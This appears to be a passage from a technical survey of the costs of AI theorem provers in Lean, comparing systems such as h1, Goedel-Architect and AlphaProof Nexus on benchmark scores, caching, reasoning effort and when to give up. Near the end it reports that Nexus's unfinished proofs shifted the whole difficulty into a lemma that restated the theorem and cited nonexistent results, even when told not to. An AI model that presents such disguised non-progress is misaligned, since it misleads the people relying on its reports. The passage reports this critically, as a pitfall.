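| Humanfia with GPT-5.5 | by September 2026 | 670 of 672 | $44.60 | all problems |
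| Humanfia with GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | 672 of 672 | $44.50 | all problems |
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | October 2026 | 598 of 672 | $1.08 | all problems, caching estimated |
| h1 with GPT-5.5 | October 2026 | 670 of 672 | $9.17 | all problems |
| h1 with GPT-5.5 and extra attempts | October 2026 | 672 of 672 | $17.86 | all problems, part estimated |

The difference in the total number of problems matters less than the difference in how cost is counted. The 660-problem version ended with the 2024 competition, and 12 problems from 2025 brought the total to 672. Hilbert's score on the larger set would be between 68.8% and 70.5%, depending on how many of the new problems it solved. The percentage for Seed-Prover 1.5 is consistent with solving either 580 of 660 problems or 591 of 672.

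Hilbert's cost is the least certain figure. Chung and colleagues estimate it at $244, which is exactly what 24.4 million tokens would cost at $10 per million. If they calculated it this way, they used the same price for every token, although some were probably cheaper. But the token count covers only successful proofs from the one-attempt run, leaving out failures and the retries behind the score of 462. Chung and colleagues consider the estimate too low.

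A reported cost can also change meaning when another paper repeats it. Requena and colleagues report that AxProverBase cost an average of $12.60 per problem across all their benchmarks. Chung and colleagues give $12.60 as its average on PutnamBench alone, and multiply it by 672 problems for a total of $8,467. The PutnamBench cost could be higher or lower, because the original average includes both easier and harder benchmarks.

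The clearest comparison in the table is between h1 and Humanfia, both using GPT-5.5. Both solved 670 problems and report the average cost over the whole benchmark, but Humanfia cost nearly five times as much. The gap between $1.08 for h1 and $1.47 for Goedel-Architect is less convincing because it depends on the estimate of h1's caching, and Chung and colleagues don't specify the token prices or caching behind their own figure.

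The final h1 result includes the extra attempts at the last two problems. Moalla and colleagues ran all of these attempts to the end, but the average cost of $17.86 assumes that a user would stop the others once one succeeded. Counting everything they spent raises the average to $20.99.

### Reading a scaling curve

Goedel-Architect solved 200 PutnamBench problems with its initial blueprints and 508 after 16 rounds of revision. Chung and colleagues describe this growth as roughly log-linear, so each doubling of the work adds about the same number of solved problems. Going from 1 blueprint to 17 is about four doublings, and each doubling added roughly 75 problems.

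A wide range of problem difficulty can produce such a curve. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of problems with success rates of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on per attempt. Ten attempts per problem solve most of the easiest group, a hundred solve most of the next, and each further tenfold increase solves most of another group. Revisions of a blueprint aren't independent attempts, so this is only an analogy, but it shows that steady growth doesn't require a prover to improve as it works.

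The curve gives a reasonable idea of what more revisions would bring within the range the experiment covered. It might also be a fair guide to one more doubling, which would bring the total to about 583. But it can't stay straight for much longer, because a little over two further doublings would bring the total to 672, the whole benchmark, and it may well flatten before then. The earlier part of the curve doesn't show where it will flatten, or whether a particular unsolved problem will ever be solved.

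The slope can also change with the choice of problems. On a subset of 200, Goedel-Architect solved 76.0% by its eighth revision, about the same share as on the full benchmark after 16. Cost isn't proportional to the number of revisions, because later rounds run only on problems that are still unsolved.

A curve for one method is also a poor guide to how another will perform, even with the same model. On those 200 problems, Chung and colleagues tested a simple agent that used DeepSeek V4 Flash and could run Lean and search the library. It solved 54.5% with 32 attempts per problem, using up to 100 million tokens on some problems. But h1 later solved 89.0% of the full benchmark with the same model and one attempt per problem.

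Average costs make the hardest problems look cheaper than they are. The results for h1 with GPT-5.5 show this when one divides each increase in total spending by the number of additional problems solved:

| Problems solved | Average cost over all 672 | Cost of each additional solution |
|---|---|---|
| 588 | $5.28 | – |
| 642 | $6.63 | $17 |
| 670 | $9.17 | $61 |
| 672 | $17.86 | $2,920 |

The last two problems nearly doubled the total cost.

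Aleph's costs seem to follow the same pattern. In November 2025, Logical Intelligence reported an average cost of $23 per problem for 500 solved problems. If its later averages also cover every problem solved to date, the next 137, solved by December, cost about $170 each, the 31 after that about $360 each, and the final four over $1,000 each.

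## Choosing how to spend a fixed budget

The last few problems on a benchmark can cost hundreds of times as much as the earlier ones, so it matters how a builder divides the budget. The builder first chooses which model to use and how long it should reason before each step. The builder then chooses between one long attempt and several shorter ones, decides how much of the work to prescribe, and sets a rule for giving up.

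### Reasoning effort and choice of model

Providers let users set how much a model reasons before it answers, and a higher setting can cost less overall, even though reasoning tokens are billed as output, the most expensive kind. In h1, Moalla and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on their sample of 100 Putnam problems. It solved 99 with high effort, at an average of $5.34 per problem including failures, and 89 with low effort, at $20.63. High effort also needed far fewer compilations, which probably explains the saving, since every failed edit adds Lean's reply and another round of reasoning to the conversation.

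More reasoning doesn't help every model. In AxProverBase, Requena and colleagues found that raising Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning limit from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens improved results as much as doubling the number of rounds, and cost less. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing beyond 10,000 tokens, and Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on its low and high settings. A third of Gemini 3 Pro's errors in that harness were bad imports, which more mathematical reasoning wouldn't fix. Running a few dozen typical theorems at each setting is probably the quickest way to find the best one for a particular model and harness.

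A model that costs more per token can cost less per problem. GPT-5.6 Sol costs 2.5 times as much per token as Gemini 3.1 Pro, at least for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, but in h1 it solved 90 FATE-X problems at $38 per problem, while Gemini solved 81 at $113. On easier problems, a small model can be cheaper. On the Putnam sample, Leanstral 1.5 was the cheapest of three models for solving up to 72 problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the cheapest beyond that. Leanstral's cost is an estimate based on the price of a similar Mistral model.

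One option is to try a cheap model first and pass only its failures to an expensive one. Lean catches any wrong proof from the cheap model, whereas in most uses of language models a wrong answer may go unnoticed. Suppose a small model attempts 100 theorems at $1 each and solves 70, while a large model would average $10 per theorem. Using only the large model would cost $1,000. Running the small one first costs $100. The remaining 30 theorems are harder than average, but even if the large model costs $20 for each of them, the total is $700.

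The first stage is wasted if the small model has no chance of solving the problem, which can happen with research problems. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tested a simple loop on nine open problems from Paul Erdős's list. The loop solved all nine with Gemini 3.1 Pro but none with either of two smaller Gemini models, even with 100 attempts per problem and a 24-hour limit.

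### What cached context saves

A model processes the whole conversation again at every turn. If the beginning hasn't changed since the last turn, the provider can reuse the earlier computation and charge much less for that part. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, costs $2 per million tokens of new input and 20 cents per million tokens of cached input.

Suppose a conversation starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 5,000 each turn. Over 20 turns, the model reads 1.35 million tokens, which would cost $2.70 at full price. Only 115,000 of those tokens are new. With caching, the new tokens cost 23 cents and the rest cost 25 cents, so the total falls to 48 cents.

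A harness loses this saving if it keeps starting new conversations, as AxProverBase does. On the Putnam sample, output made up 89% of AxProverBase's average cost of $17.39 per problem, compared with 34% of h1's average cost of $9.00.

h1 solved fewer problems with 200 turns between reflections than with ten, so an endless conversation isn't a good idea even with caching. Ten and fifty turns gave similar results, so the exact number may not matter much within that range. Price can be another reason to summarize, since Gemini 3.1 Pro charges double for all input and 50% more for output once a prompt passes 200,000 tokens.

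Some providers also charge for storing the context. For Claude Opus, a million tokens cost $5 as ordinary input, $6.25 to store for five minutes or $10 to store for an hour, and 50 cents each time the model rereads them. The five-minute option saves money after one reread and the one-hour option after two. A slow Lean check can take longer than five minutes, so some projects may need the one-hour option.

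Economizing on the reflection step is less useful. Moalla and colleagues gave the summarizing model only a short account of the latest work instead of the full transcript. On the Putnam sample, this cut the input cost of reflection by 95%, but the proving model then made more calls, and neither the total cost nor the number of problems solved changed much.

### AlphaProof Nexus

The loop that solved the nine Erdős problems is the most basic of four versions of AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's system for research problems. In each episode, Gemini 3.1 Pro edits a Lean file and gets the compiler's response after every edit. If the proof still has gaps when the episode ends, the model adds a comment to the file with lessons from the attempt, and the next episode starts from that file. Several copies can run in parallel without sharing anything, and they all stop when one finds a proof.

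In the full version, the copies share their work. A database stores the unfinished proofs, and a cheaper model ranks seven of them at a time by how promising they look. The system converts these rankings into Elo ratings, as used in chess. It chooses the next proof to work on by weighing each proof's rating against how often it has already picked that proof, much like the selection rule in Monte Carlo tree search.

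The full version can also send gaps to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. The database stores the result for every goal that AlphaProof has settled, so a second copy with the same goal gets the answer immediately.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full version on all 353 Erdős problems in Formal Conjectures as of early February 2026, and stopped each run after 3,000 episodes if it hadn't found a proof. It solved nine, at a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine are parts of a 1970 question about sets of whole numbers in which no element divides the sum of two larger ones.

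That price leaves out the 344 failures. Even at $100 each, they would add about $3,800 to the cost per solved problem. The budget for a similar search has to include the problems that will go unsolved, because there is no reliable way to identify them beforehand.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the basic loop on the nine solved problems only afterwards, and were surprised that it proved them all. They compared costs closely on six of the nine. The full version was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138, but about half as cost-efficient on the other four. These figures exclude AlphaProof's own cost of roughly $60 per problem, which doesn't change the outcome.

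The choice of problems favours the full version because it had already solved all of them. Nobody ran the basic loop on the remaining 344, some of which it might have solved.

### One long attempt or several

A long attempt can build on its own progress, while a new one can escape a bad start. Which is better depends on how the chance of success changes during an attempt. Suppose an attempt has a 10% chance of success in its first $50 and, if that fails, a 40% chance in the next $50, because by then it has proved some useful lemmas. One attempt costing up to $100 succeeds with probability

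1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 46%,

and two attempts of $50 succeed with probability

1 − 0.9² = 19%.

Swapping the two chances means that an attempt usually succeeds early or gets stuck. The long attempt still succeeds 46% of the time, but at least one of the two short attempts now succeeds 64% of the time.

Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with AlphaProof Nexus on the six problems from the cost comparison, using the same model. The following results are for the five that all three systems solved at least once:

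| System | Solved | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
| Basic Nexus loop, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| Full Nexus, one attempt | 76% | $317 |

One long h1 attempt did better than three basic Nexus attempts and cost less. But these costs exclude failed searches, and the two loops differ in more than length. For example, h1 has tools for searching Mathlib, which the basic Nexus loop lacks.

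A comparison within h1 avoids both problems. With failures included, one longer attempt reached 82.5% success at an average of $138, while three shorter attempts cost $202 to do at least as well. At this level of success, it was therefore better to spend the money on one longer attempt.

But the rate for a single attempt never rose above 82.5%, however long it ran. Getting a higher rate requires repeated attempts. On these five problems, three full-length attempts raise it to about 96%, and ten raise it to 100%.

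The best way to divide the budget also varied by problem. On Erdős problem 152, which is about sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, ten attempts succeeded 87.5% of the time at an average of $483, and no smaller number of attempts did as well at that price. Six longer attempts reached 94.2% at $535. These figures are rough because each problem had only 16 recorded runs.

It seems reasonable to start with one attempt and let it run as long as it is making progress, then spend any remaining budget on new attempts. If time matters more than money, the new attempts can run in parallel from the beginning.

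### A simple loop or a prescribed workflow

The systems described in the section on subgoals control when the model plans, splits and proves. Moalla and colleagues argue that such control is mostly unnecessary with current models. They draw on Richard Sutton's argument, in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. In their view, newer models absorb the strategies that workflows prescribe, so a simple loop improves with each new model and the workflow becomes redundant.

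An experiment by Chung and colleagues on 200 Putnam problems seemed to show the opposite. With the same DeepSeek model, Goedel-Architect solved 76.0% of the problems and the simple agent solved 54.5%, even though the agent had 32 attempts per problem. Goedel-Architect also used fewer tokens. It reached 50% at about 7 million tokens per problem, while the agent needed several times as many for a similar result.

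On the full benchmark, however, h1 reached 89.0% with that model, about the same as Goedel-Architect's best runs (88.8%), which had four attempts and started from informal proofs. It also matched Goedel-Architect's ordinary score of 75.6% at nearly the same cost, an estimated 46 cents per problem against 44 cents.

The agent in the first experiment was therefore a weak example of a simple loop. One likely reason is that none of its 32 attempts could use information from the others. But h1 solved 82.4% even without reflection, so other parts of the harness must matter too. A workflow may beat a simple baseline only because the baseline was poor.

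Here are the main comparisons in which both sides used the same main model:

| Problems and model | Workflow | Simple loop (h1) |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Goedel-Architect: 597 of 672 | 598 of 672 |
| PutnamBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Goedel-Architect: 642 of 672 | 642 of 672 |
| Putnam 2025, Claude Opus 4.7 | MerLean-Prover: 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| FormalQualBench, four hours, Opus 4.6 | OpenGauss: 8 of 23 | 6 to 8 of 23 in four runs |
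| FormalQualBench, four hours, Opus 4.7 | MerLean-Prover: 9 of 23 | 8 of 23 |
| FormalQualBench, no time limit, Opus 4.7 | MerLean-Prover: 10 of 23 | 9 of 23 |

Goedel-Architect also used a second DeepSeek model in both of its rows. OpenGauss is a set of instructions from Math Inc. that guides Claude Code through planning, proving and review.

The scores are close everywhere, although MerLean-Prover solved one more problem than h1 in each of its three comparisons. The costs differ more. On FormalQualBench with the four-hour limit, each successful proof cost $101 with MerLean-Prover and $18 with h1. So a workflow may add a problem or two, but the same money would pay for several more h1 attempts. When Moalla and colleagues replaced Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8, h1 solved 13 theorems. MerLean-Prover would probably improve with the newer model too.

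The models in these comparisons may have seen some of the problems or their solutions in training. If so, both methods would solve those problems easily, and the table would understate any benefit of a workflow.

### Where a workflow still helps

MerLean-Prover and h1 differed on Burnside's theorem on permutation groups, which FormalQualBench calls BurnsidePrimeDegree. MerLean-Prover, which kept expanding its plan, finished the proof in 3 hours and 12 minutes. Eleven h1 attempts with the same model failed, and together they cost $6,000 and took 255 hours. Bad luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large, which suggests that the explicit plan helped.

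Erdős problem 125 is the other clear case. It concerns the sums formed by adding a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 to a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether these sums make up a positive share of the integers, as measured by lower density (the smallest share that keeps recurring as the range grows). They do not, and the full version of Nexus proved this in half of its attempts, each of which used ten copies of the prover. The basic loop succeeded in one in ten groups of the same size.

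One run of the full version shows how the division of labour can help. Gemini wrote an outline, and AlphaProof closed every gap except a lemma that contained most of the difficulty. Gemini flagged this lemma as too large and split it into smaller ones, including one about powers of 3 that lie close to powers of 4. AlphaProof then proved the rest in under three minutes.

h1's failure on problem 125 is weak evidence about simple loops, because it came from Lean timeouts. The basic version of Nexus gives the fairer comparison.

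Even within Nexus, more structure isn't always better. When Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full version with a single prover, it did worse than the basic loop. Picking old proofs from a database seemed to help only when several provers ran at once. Three or six provers were more efficient on the easier problems, while ten did at least as well on the hardest.

A workflow can also save time. Numina-Lean-Agent, which combines Claude Code with other models, solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition in 3,889 minutes. For the hardest problem, its developers budgeted $1,000 and switched to a procedure with separate agents for planning and proving. h1 solved all 12 with GPT-5.2 alone and spent $82 on the hardest problem, but it took 9,636 minutes altogether. The two systems use different models, which may also explain part of the difference in speed.

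Some proofs are too large for a single loop. h1 works on one file, so it couldn't have handled the thousands of files in the Fermat project. Large projects also need many agents to finish in a reasonable time. When OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. Moalla and colleagues suggest letting agents communicate freely instead of assigning them a fixed hierarchy, but they haven't tested this.

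For a theorem that fits in one file, the simple loop is the better place to start because it takes less work to build and its failures show which theorems might justify a plan, a second prover or parallel agents. The comparison is worth repeating when a new model appears. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the full version because simple loops had done poorly on competition problems when they were planning the project, but these loops were no longer doing poorly by the time the team finished.

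### When to give up

Suppose one more try at a lemma costs $2 and has a 30% chance of working. The cost per expected solve is $2 / 0.3, or $6.67. If the chance is only 3%, it is $66.67. For someone who would pay $20 for a proof of the lemma, the try is worth making at 30% but not at 3%.

In practice, nobody knows the chance in advance, but each failure is evidence that it is low. Suppose half of all lemmas have a 30% chance per try and the other half 3%, and the prover can't tell which kind it is working on. After n failures, the probability that the lemma is one of the easier ones is

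0.7ⁿ / (0.7ⁿ + 0.97ⁿ).

This gives the following chances for the next try:

| Failures so far | Chance that the next try works | Cost per expected solve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5% | $12 |
| 3 | 10.4% | $19 |
| 4 | 8.8% | $23 |
| 10 | 4.0% | $50 |

With a limit of $20, the prover should stop after the fourth failure.

A prover can learn more from its failures than their number. Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, built a controller that also looks at what the failed proofs contain. Their prover splits a theorem into lemmas, first proves the theorem on the assumption that the lemmas hold, and then proves the lemmas it used. After at least two failed tries at any of these targets, the controller decides whether to try again or discard the whole split and write a new one. It calculates

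q − λc,

where q is the estimated chance that the next try works, c is its estimated cost, and λ sets how much weight cost gets. If the result is positive, the prover tries again. This is the same rule as in the example above, with λ equal to one divided by the value of a solution. For a lemma worth $20, λ is 0.05 per dollar. The first try in the table then scores 0.165 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.065, while a try after ten failures scores −0.06.

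The controller estimates c from the average length of the earlier tries. For q, it uses a simple statistical model, trained on other problems, with three inputs:

- the number of failed tries so far
- how similar the failed proofs are to each other, after removing comments and standardizing variable names
- the share of Lean's error messages that are different from one another

If the proofs have little in common, the model may be guessing, and if the same error keeps coming back, it is probably stuck.

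Rögnvaldsson and colleagues tested the controller with an 8-billion-parameter prover on 43 Putnam problems. To solve the same share of problems, it needed 28.9% less computation on average than a rule that allowed a fixed number of tries per target. In one comparison, it solved 43.6% with 28% less computation than the fixed rule needed to solve 44.0%. The saving fell to 13.1% when the controller estimated q from only the number of failures, so the contents of the failed proofs accounted for over half of the full saving.

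Better estimates of each target's chance of success could save much more. A controller given the true chances saved 62.0%. These aren't available in practice, but the result shows how much work even the improved rule wastes on targets that are too hard.

The test was small, and a larger version of the same prover had already solved all the problems. A real project will contain false statements and theorems the prover can't prove, so stopping early could save more there. But the prover in this test started each try from scratch. In a long repair loop, the chance of success can rise as the file improves, and a rule trained on independent tries might stop too soon. A builder would have to retrain the estimate on records from the actual harness.

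The same λ can divide a fixed budget among many theorems. If one theorem costs $50 per expected solve and another costs $10, moving money from the first to the second should produce more proofs. Using one λ for all the theorems shifts the money automatically, and the builder can raise λ if the money is running out too quickly. More important theorems should get a lower λ.

A falling number of gaps is an unreliable reason to continue a long attempt. Tsoukalas and colleagues looked at the highest-rated unfinished proofs for problems that Nexus had failed to solve. Many had moved the whole difficulty into a single unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Telling the model not to do this didn't prevent it. Other proofs relied on supposedly known results that did not exist. So before continuing, it is worth checking whether the remaining lemma is any easier than the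 original theorem.

If attempts keep timing out, as h1's did on problem 125, fixing the connection to Lean makes more sense than running another attempt.

An abandoned proof can be tried again later. The unfinished file and notes cost almost nothing to keep, and a later model may need far less money. h1 spent $6,000 on Burnside's theorem with Opus 4.7, then later proved it with GPT-5.6 Sol in a run whose successful proofs cost $26 on average.
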